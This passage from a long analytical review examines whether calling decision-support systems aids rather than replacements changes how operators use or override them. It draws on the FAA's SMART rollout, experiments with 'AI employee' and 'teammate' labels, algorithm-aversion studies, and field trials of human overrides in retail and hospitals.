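The figures also don't cover the other flights. A reroute that saves one aircraft 10 minutes but delays five others by two minutes each saves no time overall. The FAA could have measured the overall effect by using SMART's recommendations on some days and withholding them on others, chosen at random, then comparing delays for all the flights at the three airports. It could also have brought in the 22 centres one group at a time, in random order. Instead it extended SMART to every centre in a single step, and so gave up the easiest comparison, between centres with the tool and centres still without it.

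Rejections would be more informative about authority. The 180 recommendations that managers acted on could have come from a total of 200, meaning they rejected 10%, or from 1,800, meaning they rejected 90%. Even a rejection rate would need careful interpretation, because recommendations pass through three offices. If each office approves 90% of those it receives, only 73% pass all three, but a count at the last office would show local managers accepting 90%.

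The figures say least about safety, which was the lawmakers' main concern. Suppose that none of the 180 reroutes caused a problem. If each carried the same independent chance *p* of causing one, the largest *p* that fits this record at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − *p*)¹⁸⁰ = 0.05,

which gives *p* ≈ 1.7%, or one reroute in 60. No one thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, since controllers still separate every aircraft. But the reason for thinking so is the controllers, and the trial adds almost nothing to it.

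### The wording or the work

The union seems to have had few objections to the description of SMART as an aid. In April its president described the system as preplanning and said that people would continue to separate aircraft, according to Flying Magazine's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026). The FAA describes it in nearly the same way. The later complaint was about consultation, so a better-worded assurance would not have resolved it.

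Beyer's case supports the same conclusion. On 2 October, the congressman said that speaking to Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). A week later, he joined the request for a pause. Reassurance apparently helped a little, but he still wanted the test results. As a lawmaker, however, he does not have to work with the system.

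The union's complaint is limited evidence of whether staff were consulted or what they think of SMART. A union has an interest in being consulted whatever its members think of a particular tool, and the FAA may have talked to individual controllers or traffic managers without going through the union. Nobody has published a survey of either group. Quite possibly, traffic managers in Washington like SMART and controllers have hardly noticed it, at 3.6 flights a day.

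The comparison with URET is also a little unfair to the FAA. URET needed new equipment at each centre, whereas SMART runs in the cloud. Much of the ten years between URET's first trial in Indianapolis and its last installation was spent on contracts and hardware. But controllers in Indianapolis and Memphis had a working prototype while the FAA could still change the product. In 2026, the lawmakers' sources described people who did not even have time to learn how SMART worked.

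The wording can still affect who is held responsible. If officials say that controllers may ignore a recommendation when in fact only their managers can, an investigator could start with the controller, who had formal authority over separation but not over how many aircraft arrived. The lawmakers asked in October how the FAA would assign responsibility in such a case. Its November announcement left local managers free to refuse a recommendation and controllers responsible for the traffic, as before.

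## Experiments that change only how the system is described

The naval, medical and air traffic cases cannot show what an assurance does by itself, because something else always changed with it. The Navy called NTDS an aid while ordering captains to use it. Physicians who got more control over their programs usually got faster programs too. An experiment can hold these other factors constant and vary only the description.

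### How the design isolates wording

Suppose a researcher gives 200 ambulance dispatchers the same 50 suggestions from a program, 45 of them right and five wrong. Each dispatcher is randomly assigned to read one of two introductions. The program is described as assisting the dispatcher's judgement in one (aid framing) and as now choosing the ambulance in the other (replacement framing). Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in experience and temperament, and any difference in their average behaviour comes from the introduction or from chance.

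Researchers use the standard error to estimate how much a measured difference is likely to vary by chance. As a rule of thumb, they treat a difference of less than about two standard errors as indistinguishable from zero.

The result also depends on whether the researcher measures the dispatchers' attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Behaviour needs some care to interpret, because a group can follow more suggestions but handle fewer of them correctly. Suppose dispatchers who read the first introduction follow 49 suggestions on average, including four of the five wrong ones, and those who read the second follow 45, including one wrong one. The first group then handles 46 suggestions correctly and the second group 48.

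The design works only if participants notice and believe the description, and if the system itself stays the same. Letting participants adjust the output, for example, changes their actual control, so the experiment no longer tests only the effect of the description.

### Reviewing the work of an "AI employee"

In January 2026 Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm BCG tested the effect of calling an AI system an employee (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*). They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About two-thirds returned for the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers checked job descriptions, and finance managers checked budgets.

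Managers read one of three introductions to the same documents. In the first, the managers had used an AI tool to draft the documents. In the second, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an "AI employee" that had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart. In the third, the drafts came from Alex, a human employee with the same position. The "AI employee" version presents the machine as the author and the manager as its supervisor, but it is not quite replacement framing, because the manager had to sign off the documents in every version.

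The introductions differ in more than one word. The manager had "recently started using" the AI tool, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and some managers may have reacted to ALEX-3's apparent experience.

The main measure of review quality, the F1 score, combines two quantities. Recall (*R*) is the share of the planted errors that a manager found, and precision (*P*) is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The score is

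F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A manager who finds four of ten errors and also flags one correct passage has a recall of 0.4, a precision of 0.8 and an F1 score of 0.53.

Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. Almost all did when nothing was at stake. The researchers had expected most managers to do so and had planned a second version of the question, in which a manager who asked gained three prize tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organisation's leaders.

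On average, the "AI employee" label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes.

| Outcome | "AI tool" group | Change with "AI employee" label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.019 |
| Asked for a review with tickets at stake | 46% | +2.2 points | 4.3 |
| Accountability given to themselves | 59 points | −1.5 points | 2.7 |
| Accountability given to the AI | 14 points | +3.1 points | 1.7 |
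| Wanted to adopt AI tools | 89% | −1.6 points | 2.6 |
| Worried about their own job | 21% | −0.7 points | 3.1 |
| Comfortable managing an AI employee | 58% | +11.1 points | 4.0 |

The only clear change is in the last row, which measures an attitude and was not a main outcome. Managers may have found the idea less strange simply because they had just spent 20 minutes as ALEX-3's supervisor.

The label may have an effect despite the null result for F1, since the figures are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to a 7% rise. About a quarter of the "AI tool" group later misreported who had drafted the documents, so some managers had not taken in the label, which would weaken any effect it had.

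The widely reported findings come from the 23% of managers in the survey who said that their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Among these managers, the "AI employee" label lowered the F1 score by about 0.07 (16%) from 0.44 and raised requests for a further review by 22 percentage points (44%) from 50%. It also lowered the manager's share of accountability by about nine points and raised the AI's share by about eight.

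Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where it is credible. A manager whose company has no AI employees can dismiss it as marketing, while one who already works with them may treat the draft as somebody else's work. One manager they interviewed said a mistake by the AI is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

### Why the subgroup result is weaker evidence

The experiment assigned labels to managers at random, so the label could have caused the worse reviewing within the subgroup. But which managers worked for a company with AI on its organisation chart was not random. Of those who did, 31% worked for firms with more than 10,000 employees, against 17% of the others, and they were less senior on average. Differences like these, rather than the chart itself, might explain why they reacted to the label.

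The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, it had about 187 members, or roughly 62 for each label. Bedard registered the trial in advance (*AI Framing and Review Behavior*, 2026). The public entry shows that the labels were balanced by field, by how often managers reviewed other people's work and by their use of AI, but not by organisation chart. The detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether this comparison was planned.

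With four independent tests at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 1.25%. If the label had the same effect in both kinds of company, a gap as large as the one in requests for review would occur about 0.4% of the time, which is below that threshold. The corresponding figures for F1 scores (about 3%) and accountability (6% to 8%) are above it.

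However, asking for another review was usually the right choice under the ticket rule. Subgroup managers who read about an AI tool caught only 37% of the errors on average, and those who read about ALEX-3 caught fewer. The label made the subgroup's requests match the rule about 17 percentage points more often. In a real company, somebody would have to do the extra reviews.

The average result also limits what the subgroup can show. If F1 fell by 0.069 for 23% of managers and by only 0.004 overall, it must have risen for the other 77% by

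(0.23 × 0.069 − 0.004) / 0.77 ≈ 0.015.

There is no obvious reason for the label to make most managers more careful. Chance could easily have produced the small rise, and could just as easily have enlarged the fall in the subgroup.

Wiles and colleagues concluded that daily use of AI, firm size and working in technology did not explain the pattern. In firms with up to 1,000 employees, however, the label shifted about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, while in larger firms it shifted almost none. Yet the companies with AI on their charts tended to be large.

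Not every account of the results kept these qualifications. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues published an account in *Harvard Business Review* in May 2026. The summary in BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors but doesn't mention that this applied to a subgroup. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, which covers a July version of the paper, limits the 16% figure to companies with AI on the org chart and adds that the label changed little for most managers. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, also reports that the overall differences were not statistically significant.

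Fortune (2026) reported that the "AI employee" group was 7% more concerned about being replaced and had 10% less trust in how their employer would use AI. The March draft shows no such rise in job worries from the label. It does report that, in the earlier survey, managers were more worried and less trusting where leaders already described AI as a teammate or employee. Fortune's figures may come from that correlation, which cannot show that the description caused the worry, since leaders who talk this way may also be planning to cut jobs.

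### Radiologists and air traffic controllers

In 2021 Susanne Gaube and colleagues asked 265 physicians, about half of them radiologists, to diagnose patients from chest X-rays using written advice. Human experts had written all the advice, some of it deliberately wrong, but the researchers attributed part of it to an AI system. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but physicians with less experience of reading X-rays did not.

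The radiologists' decisions did not follow their ratings. According to the summary in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), the AI label changed neither accuracy nor reliance. Wrong advice made the physicians' diagnoses worse under either label. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists would have concluded that they were sceptical of AI, and might have expected this scepticism to protect patients from the AI's mistakes.

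In the 2010s, Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn kept the description of the system constant and changed the advice instead. Air traffic controllers first resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft. Later they saw the same traffic, disguised, with suggestions they believed came from a machine. Some suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and others were different solutions that would also have worked.

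Controllers accepted replays of their own solutions more often than other suggestions, and responded to them faster. Strategic conformance is the match between a machine's advice and the operator's own way of solving a problem. Since every suggestion appeared to come from a machine, resentment of machines cannot explain why controllers preferred some to others. A controller who turns both aircraft slightly may reject a plan that turns one of them sharply, whether a person or a machine proposes it.

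Even so, controllers rejected some of their own solutions. A person does not always solve the same problem in the same way, so operators will still reject some suggestions from a program that imitates them perfectly.

Conformance can also raise acceptance without improving decisions. If a dispatcher chooses the wrong ambulance once in 20 calls, a program that copies the dispatcher will make the same mistake, and the dispatcher will probably approve it. The program may save time, but it will not correct the errors that a second opinion should catch. Designers could try to present good advice in a form that suits each operator's habits, though this would not help when the habits themselves cause the errors.

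### Tools, teammates and lost jobs

Software companies now sell some AI systems as "teammates". Psychologists tested the word in two experiments with American undergraduates, who read about a newcomer joining an imaginary team. In the first, 485 students read about either a person or an AI system. Students rated the AI system's ability to plan and act on its own at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a "teammate" and 4.35 when it was called a "support", a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the second, all 505 students read about an AI system, and the labels were in sharper contrast: "teammate" or "tool". Students rated the "teammate" as more capable of both planning and feeling.

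The effect on acceptance was mixed. The researchers compared the labels "teammate" and "tool" on usefulness, ease of interaction and intention to work with the system, and found no significant difference on two of the three measures. They then used a statistical model to separate possible causes. In this model, "teammate" raised the intention to work with the system by 0.13 points because students saw the system as more capable of acting on its own. But with beliefs about the system's mind held constant, the word lowered the intention by 0.35 points.

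Perhaps students thought a teammate would be more capable but found the word off-putting. Random assignment protects only the direct comparison, because chance did not decide how much of a mind each student saw in the machine. Someone who likes technology may credit the machine with more intelligence and also want to use it more, and this could appear in the model as an effect of the label. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the students in each experiment, mainly for failing attention and comprehension checks.

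In a separate survey of 751 American workers who used AI at least weekly, those who saw their AI as a teammate were also more accepting of it. Workers may be more willing to call a useful system a teammate, so an employer that imposed the word would not necessarily get the same result.

Changing what managers were told about AI and jobs had a much larger effect than any of these labels. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed some 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it displaces workers, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies.

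Managers who watched the video on job losses were less inclined to adopt AI or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of them scored below the control group's average, compared with roughly half of the control group itself. They also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, but because they were less inclined to adopt AI as well, they were not planning to replace people with machines. The productivity video had no significant average effect, although it made managers with little experience of AI more willing to argue for it.

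This experiment gave managers different facts about AI in general, so it did not test framing alone. It is relevant to the promise that a machine will not replace anyone because it shows how strongly managers react to the opposite message. But none of the videos contained that promise, and reassurance may not help even if a warning does harm. Before watching any video, more than half of the managers expected AI to complement workers and only 13% expected it to displace them, so most would have learned little from hearing that AI was an aid.

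### Professional identity threat

Operators may resist a machine even when their jobs are safe. Researchers use the term professional identity threat for the fear that a technology will undermine the expertise, independence or standing that defines a profession. In 1980, Teach and Shortliffe asked physicians about a similar concern, harm to their self-image.

*Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues, 2025) described an imaginary program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study varied whether the program explained its risk estimate, whether it gave detailed treatment advice or a general warning, and whether it asked the user to sign for the prediction and the planned treatment. Participants then rated statements, including one that the program reduced their control over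 clinical decisions.

The explanation raised trust by about half a point on a five-point scale but had no clear overall effect on identity threat. The researchers' model again separates this into opposing effects, with greater trust slightly reducing the threat and the explanation itself increasing it. They suggest that seeing how much the program can do makes people worry about their own role.

Requiring a signature increased threat by 0.34 points in the full model and by about half that in a simple comparison. Average threat was low, at 1.9 out of 5, so most participants were not very worried in any version. A signature is supposed to confirm that the clinician is in charge, but participants may have seen it as a way of making them answer for a machine's prediction. If so, they were reacting to a change in their duties, which different wording would not remove.

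Of these 292 participants, 278 were medical students, eight were physicians and six were nursing professionals. Students may not be good substitutes for physicians. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany and found that the students felt more threatened by 0.69 standard deviations, which puts the average student above roughly three-quarters of the clinicians. Both groups had chosen to take part, so the true gap could be different.

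The two groups expected nearly the same practical benefits from AI, and people who expected larger benefits did not feel significantly less threatened. Convincing doctors that a program will speed up diagnosis may therefore not reduce their worries about their own role.

Moldt and colleagues also gave each of 68 other clinicians one of three stories about AI advice, set in intensive care, emergency triage or cancer treatment and assigned by birth date. Trustworthiness ratings hardly differed, ranging from 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5. Clinicians rated explainability lower in the emergency case than in the other two. But the stories also differ in the patient and in the disagreement with the machine, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of wording. With so few clinicians, it could reliably detect only large differences.

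Evidence from companies is weaker still. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) reports that managers were 13% more likely to feel uncertain about their professional identity when leaders described AI as people. The descriptions were not randomly assigned, so the difference may come from something else those leaders did.

### Customers and the public are not operators

The reactions of patients, customers or the general public may not apply to trained staff, although writers on AI at work often cite them as if they did. A bank customer who receives advice from a program gives up no professional authority and will not face an inquiry if the advice is bad. Customers also usually know less about the subject, so a label may be one of their few clues to the quality of the advice.

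Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, tested 592 people in an online task about electricity tariffs whose prices vary over time. They described the AI's autonomy, and separately its ability to learn, in either positive or negative terms without changing the facts. Describing its learning ability positively increased trust, but doing the same for its autonomy made people rely on it less. Advertising a machine's independence may therefore put some people off. This fits the Navy's decision to stress that its computer would not fire by itself, although people choosing an electricity tariff have little in common with a ship's captain.

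*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which customers of a large German savings bank were given money to invest in personal loans. They made a first choice, received advice and then made a final choice. Some advice came from an AI alone. The rest came from bankers who had seen the AI's advice and made the final decision on what to recommend. The researchers told some customers about the AI's part in the bankers' advice and described that advice to others simply as human.

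Customers followed the joint advice more closely than the AI's own, especially for riskier loans. Hiding the AI's part in the joint advice made no significant difference. A follow-up online experiment suggested that a human's involvement reassured people emotionally, rather than convincing them that the advice was better. So saying that a person has the final say can influence the people who receive the advice, whatever its effect on that person, and could make them follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

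Rahman and colleagues found that an AI's wording can change people's decisions without changing their opinion of the AI. They asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. For half of the participants, the AI adapted its arguments to their background and values, while its recommendation and evidence stayed the same. Of these participants, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others, but they did not rate the AI as more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. The researchers changed the AI's arguments rather than its title, and a persuasive argument may have more effect than a title.

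Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey of public opinion about automation, conducted by Simon Friis and James Riley with 2,357 American adults. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% when they imagined an AI that did the job better and at lower cost. The article advises executives to take care to frame AI as augmenting workers rather than replacing them. However, the survey compared support for two uses of AI and did not test whether people are more willing to accept the same system when it is called an aid. It also did not examine how people who hold these jobs would react to a system in their own work.

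### Which outcomes move with wording

The table lists the main comparisons. "Reliance" and "behaviour" refer to choices made in an experimental task rather than at work.

| Participants | What the researchers changed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 813 managers | AI tool or AI employee | Behaviour | No average change in review quality |
| | | Intention | No average change in wish to adopt AI |
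| | | Attitude | More comfort with managing an AI employee |
| Radiologists | AI or human label on advice | Attitude | Lower ratings for AI-labelled advice |
| | | Behaviour | No change in accuracy or reliance |
| 505 students | Tool or teammate | Attitude and intention | More perceived ability to act alone, mixed effects on acceptance |
| About 2,000 managers | Information about job losses | Intention | Clearly less willing to adopt AI |
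| 292 people, mostly medical students | Signature required or not | Attitude | Slightly more identity threat |
| 592 consumers | Positive or negative account of autonomy | Reliance | Lower with the positive account |
| Bank customers | AI's part in the advice disclosed or hidden | Behaviour | No significant change |

Wording can change what people think of a machine, including how good its advice seems and whether it appears to have a mind. These effects are uneven. The "AI employee" label made managers more comfortable with the idea of supervising one, but no keener to adopt AI. Intentions fell sharply when managers heard about job losses, but that description gave them new information. The labels alone had little clear effect on intentions.

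Labels have had the least effect on the decisions of skilled people. The radiologists and the managers could inspect the work itself, and a label adds little for someone who can see the X-ray or the budget. Even so, the managers missed more than half of the errors under every label, and wrong advice misled the physicians whatever its supposed source.

None of these experiments told some working operators that a decision support system would aid them and others that the same system would replace them, then counted how often each group used or overrode it. Such a trial would need to be large. If operators overrode 10% of recommendations under one description and 13% under the other, a researcher would need about 1,800 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the number would be higher, because decisions by the same operator tend to be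 similar.

Such a study would also need to run for months. The managers had known ALEX-3 for only a few minutes when they started reviewing its documents. An operator who has worked with a machine for a year has seen it succeed and fail many times, and may have forgotten how it was introduced.

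## What happens when operators can change or refuse the output

Calling a machine an aid does not change what its operator can do with the output. Some experimenters have varied this by letting some people adjust a forecast that others had to either use unchanged or reject. Researchers have also studied workplaces where trained staff can refuse a recommendation, and in a few cases measured whether the refusals improved outcomes.

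### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. Participants read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's class rank. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Each participant then chose whether their bonus for ten further forecasts would depend entirely on their own predictions or entirely on the model's.

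Before choosing, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned how far off they had been. Others saw the model's results for 15 students, both sets of results, or neither. Most people who had not seen the model's results chose the model. Those who had seen them were much less likely to choose it, although they would have earned more by doing so.

Across five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human forecaster's results saw the model do better. When the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Even so, people who had seen the model do better were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results.

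Confidence ratings suggest why. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its results and 2.6 among those who had. People's own errors were larger than the model's, but seeing them did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. Participants equally confident in both mostly bet on the human.

Dietvorst and colleagues called this pattern algorithm aversion, but *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. The two findings are compatible if people expect a lot of algorithms and are disappointed when they see one make mistakes. In the same research by Logg and colleagues, professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than other people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

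The captains in the NTDS trials stayed confident in the equipment despite daily program failures, perhaps because plotting by hand was far worse. Their confidence is surprising, because operators see their machines err all the time, which should make algorithm aversion a serious problem at work. An admissions officer's own judgement seems a more reasonable alternative to a formula than hand plotting was to the NTDS equipment, even when that judgement is less accurate than the formula.

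### The right to adjust a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports a later set of experiments that offered people some control over a model. Participants predicted high school students' percentile scores on a maths test. Everyone learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants could use the model only if they left its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

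| What people could do if they chose the model | Chose it: 288 people in a laboratory | Chose it: 816 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Letting people adjust a forecast made a large difference, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

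People who could adjust the model also made smaller errors overall, because more of them used it. A tight limit restricts the damage they can do, as a rough calculation shows. In a third experiment, people who chose to rely on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. If the same was true online, the average error when nobody could change the model would be

0.47 × 17.5 + 0.53 × 24.5 ≈ 21.2.

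Now let people move each forecast by 2 percentiles, and suppose that every one of them makes the forecast worse by the full amount:

0.68 × 19.5 + 0.32 × 24.5 ≈ 21.1.

Even the worst possible adjustments would not reduce overall accuracy, because allowing them would lead enough people to use the model instead of their own, less accurate forecasts.

The adjustments did not improve the forecasts. In the first round of the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to a method. People who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged made the smallest errors, significantly smaller than those of people who could change the forecasts freely. In the second round, people chose their own method. Those who adjusted by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who used the model unchanged (errors of 17.9 and 18.2), while those who adjusted freely had errors of 20.3.

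People allowed to move the answer by two points accepted the system about as readily as people allowed to move it by ten. An employer can therefore gain acceptance while giving up little control, though operators may find this arrangement less attractive. High acceptance is thus weak evidence that operators have much real authority.

In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing the model's from 46% to 69%. People seem reluctant to commit to any imperfect forecast they cannot change, whether it comes from a person or a model.

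The participants were students and online workers, and Dietvorst and colleagues wrote that a study of professional forecasters would be especially informative. The method also requires an output that people can adjust by small amounts. A dispatcher either sends an ambulance or doesn't, so the closest equivalent in a control room is a limited number of overrides, as in the version where people could overrule half of the forecasts.

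### Withholding some of the advice

A machine can also leave decisions to the operator by giving advice only some of the time. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested this with 455 people recruited online, who made eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

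The researchers told one group that the AI would give advice on every decision. They told the other group that it would give advice when its input was likely to help, but it actually withheld advice on two randomly chosen decisions. On the last two decisions, participants in both groups always received a recommendation for a good option that differed from their own choice.

| Participants | Accepted the advice: AI always advised | Accepted the advice: AI sometimes withheld it |
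|---|---|---|
| 115 who rated their financial skills highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the other 340 participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they reacted, so their reactions depended on how good they thought they were.

Withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted it. When their first answer was wrong, experts with the constant adviser took its advice 57% of the time early on and 41% later, although the advice was always sound. With the selective adviser, the rate rose from 61% to 67%. The two groups of experts accepted advice at similar rates before any was withheld, so the description of the AI probably had little effect by itself, though this early comparison rests on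 few decisions.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the result to mental effort, since each recommendation gives a confident person one more thing to weigh against their own view. Self-rated experts with the selective adviser reported half a point less effort on a five-point scale. But in the researchers' statistical model, reduced effort accounts for only 2.3 of the roughly 15 percentage points of extra acceptance. Either most of the effect has another cause, or the questionnaire measured effort badly.

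Making a system easier to use does not necessarily make professionals want to depend on it. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot that answered questions about the same factory. The chatbot reduced mental workload and sped up the easier tasks, but neither system led to consistently more accurate decisions. Participants did not prefer the chatbot as the only basis for later decisions.

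### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured the value of overrides at an American car parts retailer. The retailer used a program to identify poorly selling products for removal from its stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations and kept the products. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random.

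Buyers' overrides of the program reduced profit by 5.77% overall. However, George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that they raised profit on new products by more than 23%. The program had no sales history for these products, while buyers could ask suppliers how well the products were selling elsewhere. The buyers had found some real "broken legs", cases where they knew something relevant that the program didn't, but they also overrode it on thousands of older products where they had no such information.

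Five years later, a similar experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, studied a spare parts chain whose merchants could change a sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide how much to stock. The merchants' changes raised profit by 4.92% compared with full automation.

The study's appendix shows when such changes help. Let *ε* be the error in the algorithm's forecast and *η* the merchant's adjustment. Leaving aside any constant bias, the variance of the error after the adjustment is

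var(*ε*) + var(*η*) + 2 cov(*ε*, *η*).

Every adjustment adds noise, var(*η*). Adjustments reduce the total only if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low, which makes the covariance negative, and do so consistently enough to outweigh the noise. In this chain the adjustments added 2,361 and removed 4,130, for a net reduction of 1,768. The equivalent rule for an operator's reversals is that more than half must correct an error.

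Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele calculate in *Web Appendix to “Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs”* that the tenth of products that had earned the most the year before supplied about two-thirds of the profit gained from merchants' changes to the forecasts, and the top fifth supplied nearly all of it. For some low earners, the changes reduced profit. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of the low earners, almost as many as the 82% of high earners. They could have left the forecasts for most low earners unchanged without losing profit.

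Buyers in the 2020 experiment reversed the program's conclusion, while merchants in the 2025 experiment corrected one of the algorithm's inputs and let it work out the consequences for stock. Swallow described an option like the merchants' in 1962, reminding naval officers that they could add information and have NTDS try again. Correcting an input may be the better way to use private knowledge, but the experiments cannot establish that because they also differed in the program and the decision.

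*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar split at another large retailer, where managers' overrides improved forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but harmed them when managers were responding to pressure from stakeholders or to badly designed incentives.

In Alibaba's warehouses, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and how to arrange the items. Sun and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Sometimes the packer had information the algorithm lacked, such as that a coat could be squashed into a smaller space. In other cases the prescribed arrangement was too complicated to follow, so the packer used a bigger box.

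Alibaba responded by changing the algorithm to predict when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomised trial, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8% of these packages, and packing them took 4.5% less time. The packers overrode fewer instructions because the instructions were closer to what they would have done anyway, not because they had become more obedient.

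At the fashion chain Zara, one manager in each country sets the prices for clearance sales. A 2008 pilot of a program that recommended markdowns raised revenue by almost 6%, but after Zara introduced it widely in 2010, managers often ignored it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, traced this to the managers' long-standing habit of trying to clear stock quickly, whereas the program aimed for the most revenue and sometimes recommended waiting. The longer a product's stock was likely to last, the more often managers departed from the recommended price.

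Zara deliberately left managers free to deviate from the program's recommendations, so it tried to increase adherence by changing what they saw on the screen. Showing the revenue figure that the program was maximising had no significant effect. After Zara added a reference point that made the figure easier to interpret, adherence among managers of franchised stores rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue, but deviation was not randomly assigned. Managers with unpopular stock might have both deviated more and earned less.

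*Automating the B2B Salesperson* describes a field experiment at an aluminium retailer, where researchers built a model of how each salesperson set prices. Salespeople saw their own model's price and could adjust their quote. Profit on these quotes was 11% higher than on quotes made without the model. Even a program that copies its operator's mistakes can help, because it applies the same policy every day, which people do not.

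### Overrides in hospitals

Many hospital programs check every prescription, so they interrupt doctors far more often than a pricing tool interrupts a manager. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2014 that prescribers at American outpatient clinics overrode 53% of about 157,000 medication alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate, for example because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble.

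In a study published in 2018, Adrian Wong and colleagues reviewed about 2,400 overridden alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 cases of actual or potential harm from a drug per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides without distinguishing between the two would mostly have discouraged good decisions.

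Radiologists can also stop using a program's results altogether. In 2022 Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina published a study of three departments in an American hospital where radiologists used AI tools for diagnosis and were free to reject the results. According to the summary by Wolczynski and colleagues, radiologists in two departments found the AI's results so demanding to deal with that they left them out of their final judgements. Radiologists in the third developed ways of questioning the results and did use them.

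A program can also influence doctors who reject its advice. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, observed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they planned treatment for sepsis. The physicians saw several kinds of information from AI, including unusual features of the case, what colleagues had done for similar patients and a recommended plan. Some of this information helped them resolve a contradiction or consider an alternative. A physician might reject the recommended drug because of a test result that the same program had highlighted, and a simple log would record this as an override.

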